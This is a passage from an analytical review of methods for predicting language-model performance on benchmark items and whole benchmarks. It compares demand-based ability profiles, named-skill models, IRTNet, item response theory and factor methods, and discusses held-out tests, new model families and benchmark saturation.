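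On unseen items from the same benchmarks, IRTNet had an AUROC of 0.750 to 0.754, compared with 0.722 for the named skills. IRTNet used between 232 and 1,024 dimensions, so its higher score doesn't favour few dimensions over many. The gap suggests that requiring named dimensions reduces accuracy somewhat. The number of dimensions made little difference for either method. With 50 to 500 named skills, the AUROC stayed between 0.716 and 0.721.

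The named skills predicted scores on whole benchmarks better than IRTNet did. For MATH, the correlation between predicted and actual scores across models was 0.977 with the named skills and 0.852 with IRTNet. For IFEval, a test of following instructions, the correlations were 0.966 and 0.718. Which method predicts better can therefore depend on whether one is predicting single items or averages.

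Arda and colleagues also tested how much the network's predictions depend on information about the particular model. They gave the same average profile to 200 models that the network hadn't seen, and it could still rank each model's items with an average AUROC of 0.682. Fitting a separate profile to each model, using its answers to 7,618 other items, raised this only to 0.693, but cut the average error in predicted benchmark scores from 9.5 percentage points to 4.2. Separate profiles therefore made predictions of a model's overall performance much more accurate, but barely improved predictions of which items it would get right.

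A better description of the items might reveal larger differences between systems. Using several abilities per model already helped to choose which model should answer each question. A router that used one overall ability per model chose a model with the right answer 61.1% of the time, and always using the strongest model gave 61.6%. Routing with skill profiles gave 65.7%, and routing with IRTNet gave 63.1%.

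Arda and colleagues also point out that on 38% of the test items, at least one model with no more than 13 billion parameters succeeded where the strongest model failed. I wouldn't read much into that, because with thousands of models in the pool, some small ones will guess a multiple-choice answer correctly.

In the hardest test, which held out IFEval and MuSR together, the AUROC of predictions from the named skills fell to 0.469, slightly worse than chance. One reason is that this left 15 of the 100 skills with no training items, though most IFEval items involved only skills that still had some. The researchers don't report IRTNet's result on this split, so we don't know which approach predicts better on new benchmarks.

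### What would a fair contest look like?

A fair contest would change one thing at a time. Four predictors would be enough:

| Predictor | Description of each item | Description of each system |
|---|---|---|
| Simple difficulty | One difficulty rating | One ability |
| Linear logistic test model | 18 ratings, combined into one difficulty | One ability |
| Few latent abilities | 18 ratings, used to predict the item's loadings | Two to four abilities |
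| Full profile | 18 ratings | A separate weight for each rating |

The gap between the first two predictors would show what extra ratings add to the description of items. The gap between the second and the fourth would show what extra dimensions add to the description of systems, and the third would show whether a few dimensions are enough. All four should also take unguessability as an input. They should use the same type of learner, because otherwise a random forest's flexibility could be mistaken for an advantage of the ratings.

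The items could come from the existing battery, with some newer benchmarks added. Fifteen systems are too few to estimate latent abilities, so the contest would need at least several dozen, from many developers. It should hold out all benchmarks from one source at a time, and also whole model families. For each held-out system, every predictor would use the same results from the training benchmarks.

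All four predictors also need equal access to results on the new benchmark. In one round, no system would have attempted it, which is the insurer's situation with new claims. In a second round, the predictors would all get the results of the same dozen other systems. The second round is closer to how people use latent factors in practice, and it would show whether demand ratings still improve the predictions once real difficulty data are available.

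The main measure should be AUROC for each system within each held-out benchmark, with a Brier skill score to check the predicted probabilities. Researchers could also average the item predictions to compare errors in whole benchmark scores. They should choose the number of latent abilities using only the training data.

Comparing predictors with few and many dimensions requires many benchmarks. Suppose the difference in AUROC between two predictors varies across benchmarks with a standard deviation of 0.05. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.02 would then require about 50 independent benchmarks. For a difference of 0.005, the gap between six inputs and 19, it would require almost 800. The existing 20 benchmarks therefore can't show whether the last 13 inputs improve the ranking of items on new benchmarks.

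### Testing whether the dimensions are real

Inputs can predict success without measuring a cognitive ability. Zhou and colleagues don't treat atypicality, volume or unguessability as cognitive abilities, yet together the three predict success on random items slightly better than the difficulty rating does, with an AUROC of 0.809 for GPT-4o.

The other 16 ratings do much better. They reach 0.827 without the three and lead by 0.087 on new benchmarks, so they contain more than quirks of test design. But the extra information could be a finer measure of general difficulty, spread over 16 scales that tend to rise together.

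Prediction also can't identify the right dimensions, because different sets of dimensions can give identical predictions. Suppose a linear model uses ratings for logic and comprehension. If we replace them with their sum and difference and adjust the weights, every prediction stays the same. The sum and difference would be odd abilities, but no held-out test of that model could show that they are the wrong ones. Accurate prediction is evidence that the ratings contain useful information, but not that this information is divided into the right dimensions.

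When Arda and colleagues retrained IRTNet, for example, from different starting points, a given dimension in one run had an average correlation of about zero with the same dimension in another. Even after rotating the runs to match as closely as possible, the average was only between 0.10 and 0.43. IRTNet still predicted unseen items better than the named skills did, although the named skills had a correlation of 0.96 between runs. That high correlation doesn't prove the skills are real either, because the fixed labels force each dimension to keep its meaning.

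A more demanding check is whether a system's profile improves on predictions made from its scores on familiar kinds of test. Arda and colleagues compared each model's estimated mastery of a skill with its accuracy on unseen items that require the skill. The average correlation was 0.35 after they removed the effect of overall accuracy, but randomly reassigning the skill labels within each benchmark still gave 0.22. When they removed the effect of accuracy on each of 38 subtasks, the correlation fell to 0.021, so the skill profiles added almost no information to the subtask scores.

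The model abilities that Zhang and Gong estimated were fairly consistent between benchmarks, with a median correlation of 0.66. The same result would appear if some models were better than others at everything. The evidence for separate abilities would be stronger if algebra on one benchmark correlated better with algebra on another than with geometry.

Evidence from outside AI can help because it doesn't depend on predicting AI success. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) compares the demand levels with estimates of how many people worldwide could solve each item. The steps between levels are uneven. In some cases, estimated human success drops by much more than the intended factor of ten between levels 2 and 3, while for comprehension it stays fairly flat as the rated level rises.

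Uneven steps are a problem for the formula that subtracts demands from abilities, but they matter little for the random forest. The flat result for comprehension is more worrying, because it suggests that items with higher ratings may not be harder for people. However, the estimates of human success come partly from language models, so they are not a firm standard.

The best test would change one demand at a time. A researcher could rewrite a set of syllogisms with fewer overlapping categories, while keeping the length, vocabulary and answer format the same. If logical reasoning is a separate ability, systems with weak logic and good comprehension should improve a lot, and systems with the opposite profile should improve much less. Simplifying the wording but not the logic should have the reverse effect. A single measure of general difficulty could predict that both changes would make the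 items easier, but it couldn't predict which systems would benefit more from each.

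## Do the predictions hold for newer model families?

Most of the tests described so far predict how systems that researchers have already measured will perform on new items. But the insurer will often need predictions for a newly released model when nearly all the available results are for older ones.

### What does each approach need from a new system?

An analyst using a low-dimensional representation needs enough of a new model's scores to place the model on the existing factors. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) describes how to do this with item response theory. The analyst estimates each item's difficulty and discrimination from earlier models' answers, keeps those values fixed, and finds the ability level that makes the new model's answers most likely.

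Suppose three questions have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, all with a discrimination of 1, and the new system solves two of them. Its most likely ability is about 0.8, the value at which the expected number of successes is also two. The system's predicted chance of solving a fourth question of difficulty 2 is 23%. Three answers would leave the ability very uncertain, so a real test needs more questions.

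Training compute can sometimes replace the scores. Ruan and colleagues found that the first component closely follows compute within a family, so a forecaster can estimate that component for a larger model in the family before anyone runs it. This is harder for a new family because nobody knows how efficiently its developers turn compute into capability.

Cai and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which each family has its own starting level in every skill, and these levels have a standard deviation of 1. By their coefficients, starting one standard deviation higher in mathematics helps a model with a billion parameters as much as training it on 3.6 times as much data. For a family with no tested members, the forecaster can only assume average starting levels and widen the prediction interval.

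A demand-based representation requires more testing of each new system. Zhou and colleagues run the system on all 16,108 items of their battery and estimate its abilities from the resulting curves. To get the best predictions, they also train an assessor on the results.

Zhou and colleagues also offer a light battery of 6,179 items. To build it, they compared each item's ratings with those of its ten nearest neighbours. They counted an item as redundant if the average squared distance was below 0.21, and removed 90% of the redundant items at random. These figures imply that about 11,000 items, more than two thirds of the full battery, were redundant. Zhou and colleagues suggest the light version for expensive systems and for comparing models during development, but recommend the full battery for final results. Even if the two versions give similar ability profiles, an assessor trained on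 the light version might not predict as well.

| Method | What the new system must run | What the method predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling curve for a known family | Nothing, if its size and amount of training data are public | Benchmark scores |
| Two general factors | About five benchmarks | Scores on other benchmarks |
| Similarity to known models | 4,096 short text completions | Benchmark scores |
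| Reference items | About 100 items | Success on single items |
| Light demand battery | 6,179 items | Ability profile and success on single items |
| Full demand battery | 16,108 items | Ability profile and success on single items |

Running five benchmarks can take as much work as running the full battery, since MMLU-Pro alone has about 12,000 questions. But developers usually publish scores on popular benchmarks when they release a model, so the insurer may not have to run them. It would probably have to run the demand battery itself.

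### Why the demand-based tests don't cover new systems

In the main demand-based experiments, each assessor was trained on one system's answers and predicted that system's answers to other items. The experiments held out tasks and benchmarks but no systems. The same is true of the mathematical ability profiles that Zhang and colleagues estimated for 41 models.

The pooled assessor, which Zhou and colleagues trained on all 15 systems together, looks like an exception. Its AUROC was 0.838 on random items, 0.812 on held-out tasks and 0.735 on held-out benchmarks. (The table's caption lists only the six selected inputs, but the text explains that the assessor used all 19, plus an identifier for the system.)

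The forest cannot predict a new system's results because it relies on an identifier for each system. It can learn that items with a logic demand of 4 are usually too hard for Babbage-002 and usually manageable for o1, but a sixteenth system's identifier would not appear in the training data. Zhou and colleagues suggest describing the systems in another way, which they leave for future work. An ability profile is the obvious choice, but the forest would have only 15 profiles to learn from.

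On held-out benchmarks, pooling raised the AUROC for R1-Distilled-Qwen-7B from 0.676 to 0.691 but lowered it for o1 from 0.710 to 0.671. The pool included three other models from the distilled model's family, which may have helped. But it also included o1-mini, which is closely related to o1, so having related models in the pool can't fully explain the difference.

*ModelLens* (2026), a paper on recommending models for a user's task, points out that holding out random results or whole datasets still tests a recommender on the same population of models that it learned from. The paper therefore adds a stricter test that moves every result for certain modern families into the test set. The recommender keeps an identifier for each of these families but learns nothing about it during training. The paper also uses predictions on models outside the training set to decide when to stop training.

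### Early tests with held-out systems and families

Ye and colleagues had results for 51 models from only six families. Their random split is weak evidence about new models. Their stricter test, which had an R squared of 0.86, was closer to the conditions of a real release because the predictor used a family's scores on some tasks to estimate its scores on the rest.

They also looked for the most informative tasks to run first, testing each choice on a model family whose results on the remaining tasks the predictor hadn't seen. An eight-task set found by random search did as well as the 24 tasks of BIG-bench Hard. In one comparison, predictions based on BIG-bench Hard favoured the wrong model. They implied that a two-billion-parameter BIG-G model beat GPT-3 Large on 20% of tasks and lost on 10%, but it won on 14% and lost on 30%.

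Predicting the results of larger models was harder still, as Ye and colleagues report from two tests, one holding out the largest GPT-3 model and the other the largest PaLM model. Their predictions improved considerably when they used a tenth of the held-out results for training or tuning. Even a small trial of a new system can therefore help prediction much more than knowing its size.

In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) held out one model family at a time, using none of its benchmark scores. They borrowed a measure of genetic similarity from biology. Every model completed each of 128 text fragments 32 times, and two models counted as similar if their completions often began with the same four characters. The researchers reduced these similarities to 15 numbers per model and fitted a logistic curve to predict each of six benchmark scores from those numbers.

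The average correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.68, which corresponds to about 48% of the variance. Within single families it was 0.64, so the method did more than separate strong families from weak ones. However, correlation ignores constant errors, so it could be perfect within a family even if every prediction for that family were 20 points too high. The test covered only open models, partly because chat services add hidden text to the prompt, which makes completions harder to compare.

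Neither study predicted results on single items, but Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024) did in *100 instances is all you need*. They ran the new system on about 100 reference items. A general assessor trained on older systems then predicted the new system's result on another question from its results on the reference items and a numerical description of the question. In most of their tests, that description was the question's similarity to each reference item. If a new system fails the reference items that most resemble an insurance claim, such an assessor can predict a lower chance of success on the claim.

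They tested this on two collections:

| | Reasoning collection | HELM-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 37,529 from 22 datasets | 4,285 from six datasets |
| Training systems | Eight OpenAI models, up to GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 models, none from Anthropic or Meta |
| Test systems | Four versions of GPT-4 | Four Anthropic and four Meta models |

On random items, the general assessor did almost as well as assessors trained separately on each new system. On the reasoning collection, a separate assessor needed 26,270 of the new system's results, while the general assessor needed its results on only 100 reference items. Choosing the reference items at random worked about as well as the more elaborate methods.

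All the assessors did worse on unfamiliar datasets. In four of seven such tests, the general assessor did worse than at least one of two simple baselines, one that ignored the new system's answers and one that used only those answers. The separate assessors also did badly on some of these datasets, even though they had thousands of the system's own results. For these models, a new kind of question was therefore a bigger obstacle to prediction than a new system. The assessors may have done well on random items partly by learning which datasets are easy, as in other random splits.

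*PredictaBoard*, the 2025 follow-up, makes it easier to test a new model with existing assessors, or a new assessor with existing models. But Pacchiardi and colleagues train each of its baseline assessors on the results of the model it predicts, so these assessors don't apply anything learned from older models.

### Forecasts checked against later releases

A split by release date is closest to the insurer's situation. Ruan and colleagues' check on 20 later models was an early example. The most extensive recent one is *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, in which Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and others far newer than o1. Only 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score.

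The BenchPress method converts the scores to log-odds and describes each model with two numbers. Using two factors gave a lower error on hidden scores than any other number of factors tried.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores for each of 27 models, using only models released before it. With five of the new model's own scores known, the median error on its other scores was 4.83 percentage points.

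The median error of 4.83 points is small enough for deciding whether a benchmark is worth running, but often too large for choosing between two leading models. Half the errors were larger. Some error is unavoidable with public data because, as the researchers note, changing the testing software can move a score by more than five points.

The test shows that two factors can remain useful across many releases, but it doesn't test new families separately, because earlier models from the same developer can stay in the training data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos find that accuracy depends on having similar models and recent ones to learn from. Like other factor methods, BenchPress needs other models' scores on the target benchmark before it can make predictions.

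Cai and colleagues' prediction intervals are easier to interpret in this respect. For each model they held out, the researchers also removed models of the same size derived from it, so the only models left from its family were smaller. The intervals' good coverage therefore supports forecasts for a larger member of a known family, but not for a family with no tested members.

### What happens when training methods change?

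Forecasts based on factors assume that the relation between familiar scores and the target stays the same. In the earlier insurance example, reading had a loading of 10, maths had a loading of 20, and the claims score rose with the factor score. Suppose a new kind of training raises maths to 90% but leaves reading at the average of 70%. The factor score would then be 1.6, giving a forecast of 65% for claims. But if checking claims depends mainly on reading, the true score could be close to 27%, the middling system's score.

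A factor score of 1.6 implies familiar scores of 86% in reading and 82% in maths. The reading estimate is 16 points too high, compared with 4 points for the earlier new system. A misfit this large is a warning, so a forecaster should check for one before relying on the claims forecast. The check needs at least two scores that depend on different skills, so more maths benchmarks wouldn't help.

Real training changes can be this selective. Cai and colleagues found that the chat versions of the Yi-1.5 models were clearly better than the base versions at following instructions, but differed little in the other skills. They treat fine-tuned models as separate families because the effect of fine-tuning is hard to predict. The relation used in Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's regression method also failed to hold for stronger systems, where the method did much worse than a plain average.

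Zhou and colleagues argue that any result based on variation in a population of AI models needs revisiting every year. Their ability estimates avoid this problem because each uses only one system's results. But an assessor still has to learn how demands relate to success for each new system, and the larger AUROC drops for reasoning models show that this relation can differ between generations.

### When benchmarks and rating scales run out

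A benchmark becomes less informative about new systems as scores approach 100%. In log-odds, the step from 98% to 99% is as large as the step from 50% to 67%. But on a 200-question test, the standard error at 98% is about one point, so chance alone could produce that step. Errors in the answer key also keep even a perfect system below 100%.

Low-dimensional methods can add harder benchmarks and connect them to the old ones through models tested on both. The public leaderboard that Cai and colleagues used introduced harder benchmarks when its first set became too easy. Their data include 168 models from the first version and 215 from the second, but only 98 appear in both. If those 98 models have unusual strengths, they will distort the connection between the old and new benchmarks.

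*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) takes old questions that three models all answer correctly and tests whether the way a model solves them reveals its capability on harder ones. It uses past releases, and measures their true capability by applying item response theory to the harder questions, with each question's difficulty held fixed over time. One obstacle is that companies don't consistently provide their models' full reasoning, which may be the most informative part of the response.

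When the demand battery saturates, models fail too few of its items. o1 fails about 2,500 of the 16,108 items. A newer system that solved 97% would fail about 480, or about 185 on the light battery at the same rate. If the graders also marked 2% of its correct answers as wrong, they would add about 310 false failures on the full battery, and roughly two in five recorded failures would be grading errors.

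The ability estimates would become uncertain too. Suppose a system solves 95% of the items at every level from 1 to 5. The fitted curve must fall to zero by the imaginary point at level 20, but there are no data between levels 5 and 20. Curves that cross 50% anywhere from about level 8 to level 17 can fit all of these points to within five percentage points. The ability estimate would then depend more on the fitting method than on the system.

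Zhou and colleagues designed the scales to be open-ended and propose adding levels 6 and above. By their rule of thumb, between about one person in 33,000 and one in 330,000 could solve a level-6 item. Success becomes ten times rarer with each further level, and level 10 would require a sample of ten billion people, more than the world's population. The highest levels would therefore need a definition that doesn't depend on how many people succeed.

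Even level 6 would require new items and a rater that can distinguish them from level 5 items. There appear to be no published rubrics above 5+, and no published profiles of the leading 2026 models on the 18 scales. The *Nature* version appeared in 2026, but its newest systems are the Qwen models distilled from R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. The demand-based results are therefore still evidence about an earlier generation, whereas low-dimensional forecasts have recently been tested on new releases.
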